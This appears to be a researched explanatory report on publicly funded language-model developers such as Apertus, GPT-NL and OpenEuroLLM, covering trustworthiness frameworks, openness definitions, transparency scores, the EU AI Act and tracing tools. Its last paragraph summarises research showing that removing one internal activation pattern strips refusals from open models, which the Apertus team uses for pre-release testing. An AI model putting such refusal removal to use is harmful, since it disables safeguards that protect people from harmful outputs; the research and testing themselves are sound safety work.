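# Value-aligned and transparent AI models from public developers: what trustworthiness would require in practice

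## What are public AI developers, and what would make their models trustworthy?

A public AI developer is an organization that trains AI models mainly with public or charitable money and for a stated public purpose. Most are universities, national research institutes or consortia of the two, and they train large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies make nearly all the well-known models and usually keep their training data and methods to themselves. Over the past few years, publicly funded groups in Switzerland, the European Union, the Netherlands, Singapore and Abu Dhabi, and a charitably funded institute in the United States, have built alternatives and promised to document how they did it.

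Public AI developers describe their models in similar terms. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in September 2025. In EPFL's announcement, *Apertus*, the EPFL professor Martin Jaggi called it a blueprint for a "trustworthy, sovereign, and inclusive AI model". TNO, the Dutch applied research institute that leads the Netherlands' national model, lists the project's values as "trustworthy, transparent, reciprocal and sovereign" on its project page, *GPT-NL*. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium with EU funding, promises models that are "truly open", "compliant" and "diverse" in *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*.

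Words like "open" and "trustworthy" justify spending tax money on something that companies already sell and sometimes give away. Anyone with the right files can check whether training data is open, but it is much less clear what to check to find out whether a model is trustworthy, or who would be responsible for checking.

### How developers make a language model

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Tokens are short words or fragments of longer ones, and a separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into them beforehand. A tokenizer with few Finnish or Czech fragments in its vocabulary needs many tokens for a Finnish or Czech page, so less of the page fits into the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. OpenEuroLLM therefore trained its own tokenizer on European languages. According to GeekRadar's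 *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026), it averages 2.12 tokens per word over Wikipedia articles in 38 languages, compared with 2.31 for a smaller version from the same consortium.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer has the model predict each next token in a very large collection of text. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next tokens more probable. It does this by reducing the loss, which at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. The developer tracks the average loss. The loss at a position is 0.69 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, and 2.30 if it gave a probability of one in ten.

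Even a small project involves training on a large scale. A March slide deck from the Dutch GPT-NL team lists 26 billion parameters (weights), 88 Nvidia H100 processors, and three passes through about 540 billion tokens, with each pass taking about six weeks (GPT-NL, 2026). That comes to about 1.6 trillion tokens, though another slide gives 1.8 trillion. The first Apertus models used 15 trillion.

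Developers do not write facts or rules into a model's weights by hand, and no one can tell from the weights which web pages the developer used. A model sometimes repeats a passage from its training data, which is good evidence that the passage was there, but failure to repeat a passage does not prove that it was absent. Checking a claim about training data therefore requires the data or a reliable record of it.

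Developers also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. An outsider who has a checkpoint can run the model as it was at that point. Towards the end of pretraining, most developers make each adjustment to the weights smaller and often switch to better data. The Apertus team calls this phase cooldown, and OpenEuroLLM calls it annealing.

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. In the GPT-NL team's example, the pretrained model is asked what year *The Godfather* first came out. It answers 1972, then continues with 1974, 1976, 1978 and so on into the 1990s. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as its developer intends. The team divides it into supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference tuning towards the answers that people like better, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program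 can verify the result. In 2025 the team concentrated on fine-tuning. It had people write about 10,000 examples, and the fine-tuning run took around 12 hours. At least at this scale, the stage in which a developer deliberately shapes how the model treats its users is tiny compared with pretraining, which determines what the model has seen.

Preference tuning requires many thousands of judgements about which of several answers is best. People make these judgements slowly, so developers often use a judge model, a language model that scores or criticises another model's answers. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Apertus team used a judge model for its second generation of models. The team published the scored answers. The report also covers a further stage that trains the model towards a charter, a published list of principles.

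### Who counts as a public developer

The definition depends on funding and purpose, and Apertus easily meets it. EPFL lists CSCS and the ETH Board as funders. CSCS contributed more than 10 million processor hours on its Alps supercomputer, and the ETH Board supervises Switzerland's federal universities of technology. Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Swiss state, contributed as a partner and sells business customers access to the model.

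GPT-NL is nearly as clear a case. TNO builds it with SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), using €13.5 million from the Ministry of Economic Affairs. One purpose is to handle documents that raise legal worries when they go through a foreign company's model. IO+, a Dutch technology news site, gives police reports and government papers as examples. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* explains that users will pay for licences despite the public funding, because the terms of the subsidy require the project to recover its running costs.

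OpenEuroLLM is harder to classify because its partners include companies, but it gets enough public funding to count as a public developer. It began in early 2025 and aims to build a family of models that covers all official EU languages, complies with the EU's AI Act and finds users among European businesses. OpenEuroLLM (2026) lists 20 partners, coordinated by Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague. They include the universities of Oslo and Turku, several supercomputing centres, and firms such as Aleph Alpha and LightOn. The co-leader is AMD Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory that the American chip maker AMD bought in 2024. Press reports put the budget at €37.4 million. The EU provides €20.65 million of this, a little over half, according to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*. A Czech report, Lupa.cz's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený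 a zdarma*, puts the budget at about 860 million crowns, most of it from grants.

The consortium released its first official model, Prelude 9B, on 2 December 2026. It is a base model with nine billion parameters, and OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* warns that it has no safety filtering and that nobody should deploy it as a chatbot in its present form. The training text spans 35 languages, but English, mathematics and code make up 80% of its roughly ten trillion tokens. That share can be read as a poor start on the promise of diversity, although the remaining tokens, about two trillion, are more than GPT-NL's entire pretraining. The larger model that the consortium wants to build depends on computing time, and in March Hajič named the shortage of computing time for the final models as a significant challenge.

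The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, which trains the OLMo models, is a non-profit rather than a government body. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up in 2014. It counts as a public developer because its money is largely charitable and its stated purpose is open research. However, when the US National Science Foundation pledged $75 million in 2025 for open models under Ai2's lead, another $77 million came from Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train such models.

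The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi trains the K2 models, which are unrelated to Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot. The state funds the university, but no elected legislature votes on the money, and the university developed one of its models, K2 Think, with G42, a local technology company. MBZUAI still fits the definition, which is limited because it covers who pays and for what, but not whether the public has any say.

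AI Singapore did only part of the training for SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages. According to its model card, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, Singapore's National Research Foundation funded the model, which is based on Qwen3.6-27B from the Chinese company Alibaba. AI Singapore did only the post-training. The previous version was also based on an Alibaba model. TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025) reports that Alibaba had trained that model on 36 trillion tokens and that the collaboration added 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, under 0.3% of the original amount. A public developer in this position can answer only for the final part of the training and has to trust the original developer for the rest.

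The EUROPA project doesn't count as a public developer for now. In June 2026, the European Commission picked the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters in all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The project has a public purpose, but a company will run the training. Whether it counts as public will depend on who ends up paying for most of it.

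Seven projects as they stood in early December 2026:

| Project | Main funder | Parameters | Stated promises | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (EPFL, ETH Zurich, CSCS) | ETH Board and CSCS, with Swisscom as partner | 8 and 70 billion | Open weights, data, code, recipes and values; respect for opt-outs | Version 1.5 out since October 2026 |
| OpenEuroLLM (20 partners) | EU, Digital Europe Programme | 9 billion | Truly open, compliant, diverse | Base model out; chat version to follow |
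| EuroLLM (Portuguese-led research group) | EU research and computing programmes | Up to 22 billion | Open models for all official EU languages | Available for download |
| OLMo (Ai2) | Paul Allen's philanthropy; US science funding and Nvidia | 7 and 32 billion (Olmo 3) | Open data, code and checkpoints | Olmo 3 out since November 2025 |
| K2 (MBZUAI) | Abu Dhabi government | 70 billion (K2-V2) | Open data, code and checkpoints | K2-V2 out since December 2025 |
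| SEA-LION (AI Singapore) | National Research Foundation | 27 billion (version 4.5) | Open, efficient, safe for the region | Available; built on Alibaba's Qwen |
| GPT-NL (TNO, SURF, NFI) | Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs | 26 billion | Sovereign, transparent, trustworthy, reciprocal | Beta with partners since February 2026 |

EuroLLM has drawn the least outside attention of the seven. Hoeijmakers, a Dutch blogger who follows European AI, admits in *EuroLLM* (2026) that he had largely missed the model until he saw somebody run it on a home computer. GPT-NL's public version should come out around the turn of the year, according to *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026), a notice from CENL, the association of European national libraries.

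The projects depend on companies and on one another. Prelude closely copies the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen 3, and its training text includes Nvidia's Nemotron-CC and Ai2's Olmo-mix. Apertus 1.5 also trained on some of Nvidia's data. So "public" describes who paid for a training run and why, but seldom everything that went into it.

### Two official lists

The word "trustworthy" in these promises has an official history. In April 2019 a group of 52 experts whom the European Commission had appointed, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Trustworthy AI, in the group's definition, is lawful, ethical and robust, and it meets seven requirements:

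- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed in January 2023 with its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organisations. It also names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

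- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Both lists include safety, security, privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability, and much of the remaining difference is in how they group the same ideas. For example, the European group puts accuracy and reliability under technical robustness, while NIST treats validity as the basis for everything else on its list. Only the European list has separate headings for human oversight and for effects on society and the environment. This fits the documents' origins, since the European group started from fundamental rights and NIST from risk management.

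Neither list defines how much of each item is enough, such as a threshold for bias or an acceptable error rate, or assigns anyone to check. Both include the caveat that the items can conflict, and leave it to whoever builds or uses the system to weigh them.

Public developers run into these conflicts early. Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026) reports that the GPT-NL team removed e-mail addresses and phone numbers from its training text and built special filters for information about public figures, then found that a filter had sometimes been too strict and removed material by mistake. Some knowledge was lost for the sake of privacy, and the lists don't help developers decide how much loss to accept. They don't help with decisions about releasing weights either. TNO releases its weights under a controlled licence so that it can tell every user when a data owner withdraws, while OpenEuroLLM lets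 anyone download the weights of Prelude. TNO can justify its choice on grounds of accountability and OpenEuroLLM on grounds of transparency, which NIST puts under a single heading.

Both documents are also written for whole AI systems, which have a task and people around them, while a base model has neither. OpenEuroLLM cannot provide human oversight of Prelude, because it does not know who will build what with the model. The developers have also added aims of their own, such as "sovereign", which the Swiss and the Dutch both use but which is on neither list. The term concerns who controls a model, and a model fully under national control can still be bad.

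### Being trusted and deserving it

Developers often say they are open because openness will build trust. The GPT-NL team published its data protection impact assessment, a legal analysis of how the system could affect people's privacy. The team told Privacy First that publishing the assessment leaves an organisation vulnerable but leads to better conversations and more trust.

Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher, has argued since her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that we should aim to trust those who deserve it and mistrust those who don't, rather than simply to increase trust. People can trust someone who doesn't deserve it, such as a swindler. Trustworthiness is a quality of the party being trusted, and O'Neill analyses it as honesty, competence and reliability in a particular matter. In her example, one may trust a teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school bus. If a campaign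 makes people trust an AI model more without improving the model or its makers, the public is worse off.

She therefore advises a party that wants well-placed trust to give people evidence they can use to judge it, including evidence that could count against it. Publishing a lot of information is not enough, since people may be unable to assess it. On this view, the vulnerability that the GPT-NL team mentions is the valuable part, and any resulting trust is a by-product.

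Almost nobody will evaluate a public model themselves. A citizen who writes to a municipal chatbot is not going to search through trillions of tokens of training data first, so a few people have to check on behalf of the rest, such as journalists, auditors, rival laboratories and the occasional data owner. Even if a developer publishes everything, that does not ensure that such people exist or that they have the time and computing power to check it.

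Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the European expert group, raised a more basic objection. He wrote in 2019 that only people can be trustworthy, not machines, and that "trustworthy AI" was a marketing story. He has a point about honesty, which makes little sense as a property of model weights, but competence and reliability apply to software fairly easily. His objection still shows the need to specify what is supposed to deserve the trust, because developers' announcements tend to blend four candidates.

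Testing can show how well a model performs a task and how consistently. OpenEuroLLM reports strong multilingual scores for Prelude but cautions readers not to mistake its fluency for accuracy.

A developer can also be judged on its honesty. Xu and colleagues report that they had to discard their first training run for the smaller Apertus 1.5 model. The text data was spread across personal directories with no central list, and the run silently left out the high-quality English web pages, the mathematics and the code. They also write that automatic clean-up rules deleted parts of the prepared data during the project, and that they could regenerate it. These disclosures are mixed evidence of competence but rather good evidence of honesty, because outsiders would probably not have found out otherwise.

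A deployed product includes the model, its instructions, search functions, filters, and staff who may or may not read complaints. One GPT-NL pilot concerns Gem, a virtual assistant that nearly 30 Dutch municipalities already use and that handled close to 70,000 conversations in 2024. Computer Weekly reports that the pilot will show whether GPT-NL improves Gem's answers. Whether a resident should rely on Gem for the deadline of a benefit claim depends on the whole product, so knowing that GPT-NL's training data has no problems would not be enough to decide.

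The last institution is the one that oversees the others, and a public setting can both help and hinder its work. The ETH Board funds Apertus and also supervises the two universities that build it. The interior ministry finances three of GPT-NL's first five pilots, and the participants in the other two are TNO and the NFI, which are building the model. Privacy First reports that the Dutch data protection authority has cited GPT-NL as an example of what privacy law permits, and that its French counterpart adapted its guidelines to the project's experience. This may well be sensible regulation that learns from practice, but it also gives regulators some stake in the project's reputation. The source of this account, Privacy First, is also the organisation behind a privacy award that GPT-NL received.

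### A working test for promises

O'Neill's argument implies that a developer's promise counts when it makes a claim that an outsider could check and find false. A claim that passes this test may still be untrue, but someone other than the developer could discover that.

The claim "our model is ethical" commits the developer to nothing, because no observation would oblige the developer to withdraw it. If a user finds that the model gives callous advice to a bereaved person, the developer can reply that ethics, properly understood, allows for frankness, or that the model is ethical on the whole. The developer could instead claim that it trained the model on a published charter, or that the model refuses a given set of requests in at least 95% of cases. These claims are narrower and leave out most of what people mean by ethics, but they are still better than the original because evidence could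 show them to be false.

The claim "Our model was not trained on sites that opted out" is specific enough for an outsider to test. An opt-out is a machine-readable notice, usually in a site's robots.txt file, that its content should not be collected for AI training. The Apertus team says that it honours such notices, even for pages that other parties had collected before the notice went up. An outsider can pick a newspaper whose robots.txt file disallows AI crawlers and search the released training data for the newspaper's address. Finding a single page would refute the claim, provided that the developer has said which notices it honours and as of what date. If a company made the same claim about secret data, an outsider could not test it.

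The test favours whatever is easy to count or look up, so a developer could pass it with a long list of trivial promises. Strong claims about some of the things that matter most, such as whether a model will behave well in situations nobody has tried, cannot yet pass it.

Applying the rule to actual announcements quickly reveals differences. *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, a page by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes SEA-LION as "fully open-source". Recent versions are built on Qwen models, and Alibaba has not published the data behind those models, so the claim is false for these versions if "fully" includes the training data. OpenEuroLLM announced Prelude under the heading "Fully open, end to end" and listed the training data among what it had released. In a footnote on the same page, however, the consortium disclosed that the data for the annealing phase was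 still to come. GeekRadar puts that phase at around two of the ten trillion tokens, so on the day of the announcement the heading was wrong for about a fifth of the training.

GPT-NL is a harder case to judge. *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026), on the Dutch government's Digital Government website, states that the model was "trained exclusively on high-quality data for which explicit permission has been granted". This claim can be checked. *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, by project researchers Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, lists what the public part of the training data contains: 36 billion tokens from newly assembled Dutch collections, but also roughly 207 billion tokens of English and 232 billion of computer code from existing sets, with curated material from Common Crawl, a general archive of web pages. The project selected for permissive licences, which authors attach to their work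 so that anyone can use it. If such a licence amounts to explicit permission, the government's claim may hold for this part of the data. But most people would take it to mean that somebody had asked the owners, as GPT-NL did with the Dutch newspapers, and it is very unlikely that anyone asked a programmer whose code sat in a public archive.

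## What must a developer disclose, and what can others then check?

The checks an outsider can run on a model depend on what its developer has released. Someone with only a chat window or a paid programming interface can ask questions and record the answers. With the weights, a researcher can run the model privately, alter it and measure what happens inside it. Researchers need the training data to search it for a particular newspaper's articles or check whether it includes a benchmark's questions. To repeat part of the training, they also need the code and settings.

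Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, put these arrangements on a scale from 0, for a model that never leaves the laboratory, to 1, for a model whose parts are all public, with no restrictions on use. They acknowledge that a single scale is a simplification. One developer might publish its training data but forbid commercial use, while another allows any use of its weights but never explains where they came from, and it isn't obvious which is more open.

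### Does the training data have to be public?

For ordinary software, "open source" means that anyone may read, change and share the source code for any purpose. The term doesn't fit language models well because their weights come from running code on data, so there is no single source to publish. Companies tend to call a model open source once people can download the weights. Qiu and colleagues note that some do so even when the licence restricts commercial use, as with Llama and Mistral Large.

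The Open Source Initiative, a US non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the model's weights and the complete code for training and running it. The developer doesn't have to release all the training data, but must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and must list the datasets that others can download or buy. The Initiative reasoned that some data, such as medical records, cannot legally be published, so requiring its release would exclude every model trained on it.

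Critics such as the Software Freedom Conservancy replied that nobody can properly study or change a model without its data. They are right about checking, because outsiders can't compare a developer's description of secret data with the data itself. A hospital consortium may have excellent reasons to withhold patient records, but the public would still have to trust its description of them.

The Model Openness Framework, which researchers working with the Linux Foundation proposed in 2024, has three classes. The lowest requires the weights, a description of the architecture, a technical report and documentation of the data. The middle class adds the code for training and testing. Only the top class, "open science", requires the training datasets, the code that prepared them and the intermediate checkpoints. Staff at the European Open Source AI Index, which is run by researchers at Radboud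 University in the Netherlands, rate each model as open, partly open or closed on 14 features, without setting a pass mark. The features include the data for the base model and the data for post-training.

The three schemes can therefore rate the same model differently. If a developer releases weights and code and describes its secret data thoroughly, its model could count as open source under the Initiative's definition, reach only the framework's middle class and lose marks in the European index.

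Governments disagree as well. According to Qiu and colleagues, Singapore's governance framework for generative AI states that open-source models should come with all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain them from scratch. Recent versions of Singapore's own SEA-LION models don't meet that standard because they are built on Qwen, whose training data is undisclosed.

Restrictions on use are a separate source of dispute. Participants on the Open Source Initiative's discussion forum noticed that anyone downloading Apertus, EPFL's model, has to accept an acceptable-use policy. Among other things, users agree to indemnify ETH Zurich and EPFL against claims by third parties. This goes beyond Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that also covers the model. Participants also pointed out that a person who has accepted the policy can pass the model on under Apache 2.0, and the next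 user is then bound only by that licence. The policy somewhat weakens Apertus's standing as open source and probably does little to stop a determined abuser.

### Scoring companies on disclosure

The best-known attempt to measure disclosure, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), leaves out public developers. It scores 13 companies and excludes non-profit and academic developers because their practices differ from those of companies. Of its 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its architecture, capabilities and risks, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about misuse.

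The team asked 23 companies for reports on their flagship models and received seven. For six of the others, it gathered public information itself, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies then had a week to respond, and their responses raised scores by 9.7 points on average.

The table shows total scores out of 100 and the share of points that each company earned in four areas.

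| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Acquiring data | Properties of data | Computing | Acceptable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | 58% | 40% | 100% | 80% |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | 92% | 0% | 22% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 33% | 0% | 11% | 80% |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | 17% | 0% | 11% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
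| DeepSeek | – | 32 | 17% | 20% | 44% | 60% |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 33% | 20% | 22% | 40% |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | 17% | 20% | 11% | 60% |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| xAI | – | 14 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 60% |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Companies disclosed least about the resources that went into their models. On average they earned 9.2 of the 34 points for resources, compared with 13.8 of 30 for the model and 17.8 of 36 for its use. Eight of the 13 companies gave no information on the size, languages or subjects of their training data, but all 13 published their terms of use.

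Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits and competition discourage disclosure about data and computing. IBM still earned every point in that domain, so openness is possible despite these pressures. But IBM's case may be easier than most. IBM puts the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at about $10 million, and the developers that disclose least are those whose models outside analysts believe used the most computing power.

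The table also shows that open weights do not guarantee disclosure. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all scored in the bottom half with downloadable models, while Writer came second with a closed model.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the scoring changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several others stricter. It also scored a different group of companies. For the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by about six points, from 55 to 49, though the indicators differed between those years too. Of the companies the team contacted, 30% agreed to submit reports, down from 74%.

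Some companies did become more secretive by any measure. In 2024 OpenAI disclosed that Microsoft Azure provided its computing power, and AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training text. Neither company disclosed the same information in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* adds that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google published its Gemini 2.5 documents late. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also reports a decline in transparency, but it very likely relies on the same index, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

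A high score means that a company has disclosed a lot, not that it has behaved well. A company could earn a point for explaining how it pays its data workers even if it pays them badly. The team can also award a point when a company says it lacks some information and names the party that has it. Scores also depend heavily on effort, since companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that didn't. IBM received full marks for data, but the relevant indicator requires only that some third party has direct access to the data, not that anyone can download it. No company, including IBM, disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, which readers would need to know before trusting the results.

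Apertus would probably do very well on the questions about resources but worse on those about use, because a developer that releases its weights can't see most of what people do with them.

### What the AI Act requires

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks, to prepare four documents:

- technical documentation for regulators, covering the architecture, training process, data, computing power and energy use
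- information for companies that build the model into their own products, including its limitations
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- a public summary of the content used for training

Only the summary has to be public. The European Commission published a template for it in July 2025. The developer identifies itself and the model, and gives the type and approximate size of the training data. It also lists its sources: large public datasets by name, licensed collections, scraped websites, data from its own users, and synthetic data, meaning data generated by other models. It must name the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. The last part covers what the developer did about opt-outs and illegal content.

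A large publisher can use such a summary to find out whether its site was a major source. The owner of a small blog will often learn nothing, because the blog falls below the cut-off. The summary also does not show which pages the developer kept after filtering, so it can help start an enquiry but rarely settle one. Singapore's framework would instead require the data itself.

Makers of open-source models need not prepare the first two documents if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and the weights, architecture and usage information are public. Those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there, which helps the Swiss universities. The copyright policy and public summary remain compulsory. These exemptions don't cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a later section explains the threshold for that class.

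Qiu and colleagues point out that a model loses the exemption if its maker charges for it. GPT-NL therefore probably can't claim the exemption, even though its licence fees only have to cover running costs. Apertus should qualify because its weights are free, although Swisscom sells hosted access.

The exemption doesn't require developers to release their training data. A developer that releases its weights but keeps its data secret can therefore avoid some paperwork, while one that documents everything but charges a fee cannot. Qiu and colleagues also built a game-theoretic model of how such rules affect a profit-seeking developer. They found that the better an AI model performs before anyone adapts it, the more its developer gains by keeping it closed and selling access. A legal reward for openness has to compete with that income. Public developers have less income to give up, so they have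 less reason to stop at the legal minimum. With its first release, the Apertus team published documentation that followed the EU template.

### What Apertus 1.5 includes

Xu and colleagues divide full openness into weights, data, code, recipes and values. Under these headings, Apertus 1.5 includes:

- Weights: the final models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and seven versions from earlier stages of their training. The team stores major intermediate checkpoints alongside the final models.
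- Data: a public register with the exact version and licence of every dataset. The team also released its fine-tuning examples, its scored answers for preference tuning, and four datasets that it compiled itself, including one from Switzerland's mapping agency, swisstopo.
- Code: 14 repositories for preparing data, training and testing.
- Recipes: the order of the stages, the proportions of the data, and the training settings.
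- Values: the charter. The report's appendices also contain the instructions for the judge model and the standing instructions for the chatbot.

The recipes are detailed enough for others to question particular decisions. For example, an educational selection of English web pages made up 47.5% of the text in the first two stages of continued pretraining and 20.5% in the cooldown, while one of Nvidia's code collections rose from 5.3% to 15.1%. The report also describes how the team tested new text sources. The team trained a small model for 40,000 steps on ordinary web text and then for 10,000 steps on better text, with the candidate source replacing 30% of the better text. They added the source only if the result improved. A university group with modest computing power could repeat that test and dispute the outcome.

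Xu and colleagues write that every claim in their report "can therefore be traced to released artifacts". This is true of most claims, but not quite all. Some image collections are lists of web addresses from which the team downloaded the pictures. Anyone who repeats the download later will probably get a slightly different set, since pages disappear. The team also measured the 8-billion-parameter model after two separate rounds of supervised fine-tuning but lists only one repository for that stage, so the other version is available only if it is among the intermediate checkpoints. The criteria for manual safety tests are a larger exception, discussed below.

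### Tracing answers to the training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the most accessible use of a full release so far, a tool from the model's own developer, Ai2. The tool highlights passages in an OLMo model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data. Users can open the matching documents and often follow a link to the original web page. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data.

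Comparing every possible passage in an answer with the whole collection would take far too long, so the tool uses a sorted index with one entry for each position in the training text. Each entry is the text from that position onwards. To find the longest match starting at a given point in the answer, the tool looks up where the rest of the answer would fit in the index. The entry that shares the longest opening with it must be one of the two neighbours, so one lookup is enough. The tool does this for all starting points in parallel and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. For an answer of L tokens and a collection of N tokens, the work grows with L × log N, so a tenfold larger collection adds little work.

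Most matches are uninteresting because they are common phrases like "one of the most". The tool estimates how rare each match is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, and keeps only the rarest, at most one for every 20 tokens in the answer. It retrieves at most ten documents for each match and ranks them by how closely they resemble the whole conversation. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, this took 4.46 seconds on average.

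*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the method with an answer about Celine Dion. The program finds separate matches for her date of birth, her birthplace and her win at the 1988 Eurovision Song Contest. A model can assemble an answer from familiar pieces without having seen the whole answer before, and the combination could be wrong even if each piece is right.

Liu and colleagues describe OLMo solving a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The tool found one line of the calculation, which works out the number of ways to choose 4 items from 10, word for word in the post-training data. The match is a reason to look closer before treating the answer as evidence of reasoning. It doesn't prove that the model copied the line, since anyone working out the same quantity would write something similar.

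The developers warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer, or as evidence that the answer is true. The best-ranked documents are only moderately relevant: GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave the top document an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. The tool also misses anything the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but beyond 15 tokens it was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first. The experiments were preliminary and the paper is about competing tools, but the weakness follows from OLMoTrace's design, since every new name interrupts an exact match.

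Anyone with a model's full training data can set up the same kind of search, because the core of the software is open source. An index of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the first Apertus models would need about 130 terabytes of fast storage if it grows in proportion to Ai2's. The search might also find fewer long matches, because the Apertus team used a training method that makes the model less likely to reproduce its sources word for word. This helps with copyright but makes this form of tracing less informative.

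### Checkpoints and partial repeats

Checkpoints let researchers find out when during training a model acquired an ability or fault. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Jacob Springer and colleagues gave the same instruction training to checkpoints from different points in a small OLMo model's pretraining. The checkpoint that had seen 3 trillion tokens ended up more than 2% worse on several standard tests than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion. Researchers with only the final weights could not have noticed that the extra pretraining had done harm.

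Other researchers have resumed training from a checkpoint and changed the data. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Hoyeon Chang and colleagues inserted invented facts into OLMo's training data and tracked how quickly the model learned and forgot them. Later checkpoints were no better than earlier ones at retaining new facts, and the model forgot faster after seeing the same passage repeated than after seeing paraphrases.

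Xu and colleagues tested the smaller Apertus 1.5 model's ability to find and combine information in inputs of about 128,000 tokens. The model scored 61.5% after pretraining but only 18.9% after a first round of fine-tuning on shorter conversations. A second round with long documents raised the score to 59.5%. The developers reported these results themselves, and outsiders can use the released versions to rerun much of the comparison or look for damage that the team didn't test for.

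Complete repeats of a large training run are rare, but partial ones exist. In 2024 the chip maker AMD used Ai2's code and part of its published data to train a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on its own processors. This showed that the training method works outside Ai2, but it wasn't an audit of the original model, because the data and hardware differed and small differences accumulate over a long run.

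### Seeing without understanding

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made the best-known case against relying on transparency in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), a paper about algorithms in general. They argue that seeing inside a system is not the same as understanding it, that releasing too many documents can hide what matters, and that disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it. They also object that transparency tends to make individuals responsible for finding faults. They recommend studying both how a system works and the people and institutions around it.

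Their first point applies to language models. Neither a reader nor the developer can work out from billions of published weights why a model gave one answer rather than another. But many important claims are about what the developer did, and these can be checked without understanding how the model works, for example by searching the Apertus data for a newspaper that had opted out. The objection is much stronger against claims about future behaviour, such as a promise that a model will treat all residents fairly, because no amount of released data can establish them. Those claims need tests of the model and of the service built around it.

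Open weights also let researchers examine a model's internal activity, which they can't do through a chat window. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusals in 13 open models depended largely on a single pattern of this activity, and that removing it made the models comply with harmful requests. This is far from a full understanding of the models, but the Apertus team now applies the technique to its own candidate models before release, so that testers can see what a model would do for someone who had removed its refusals.

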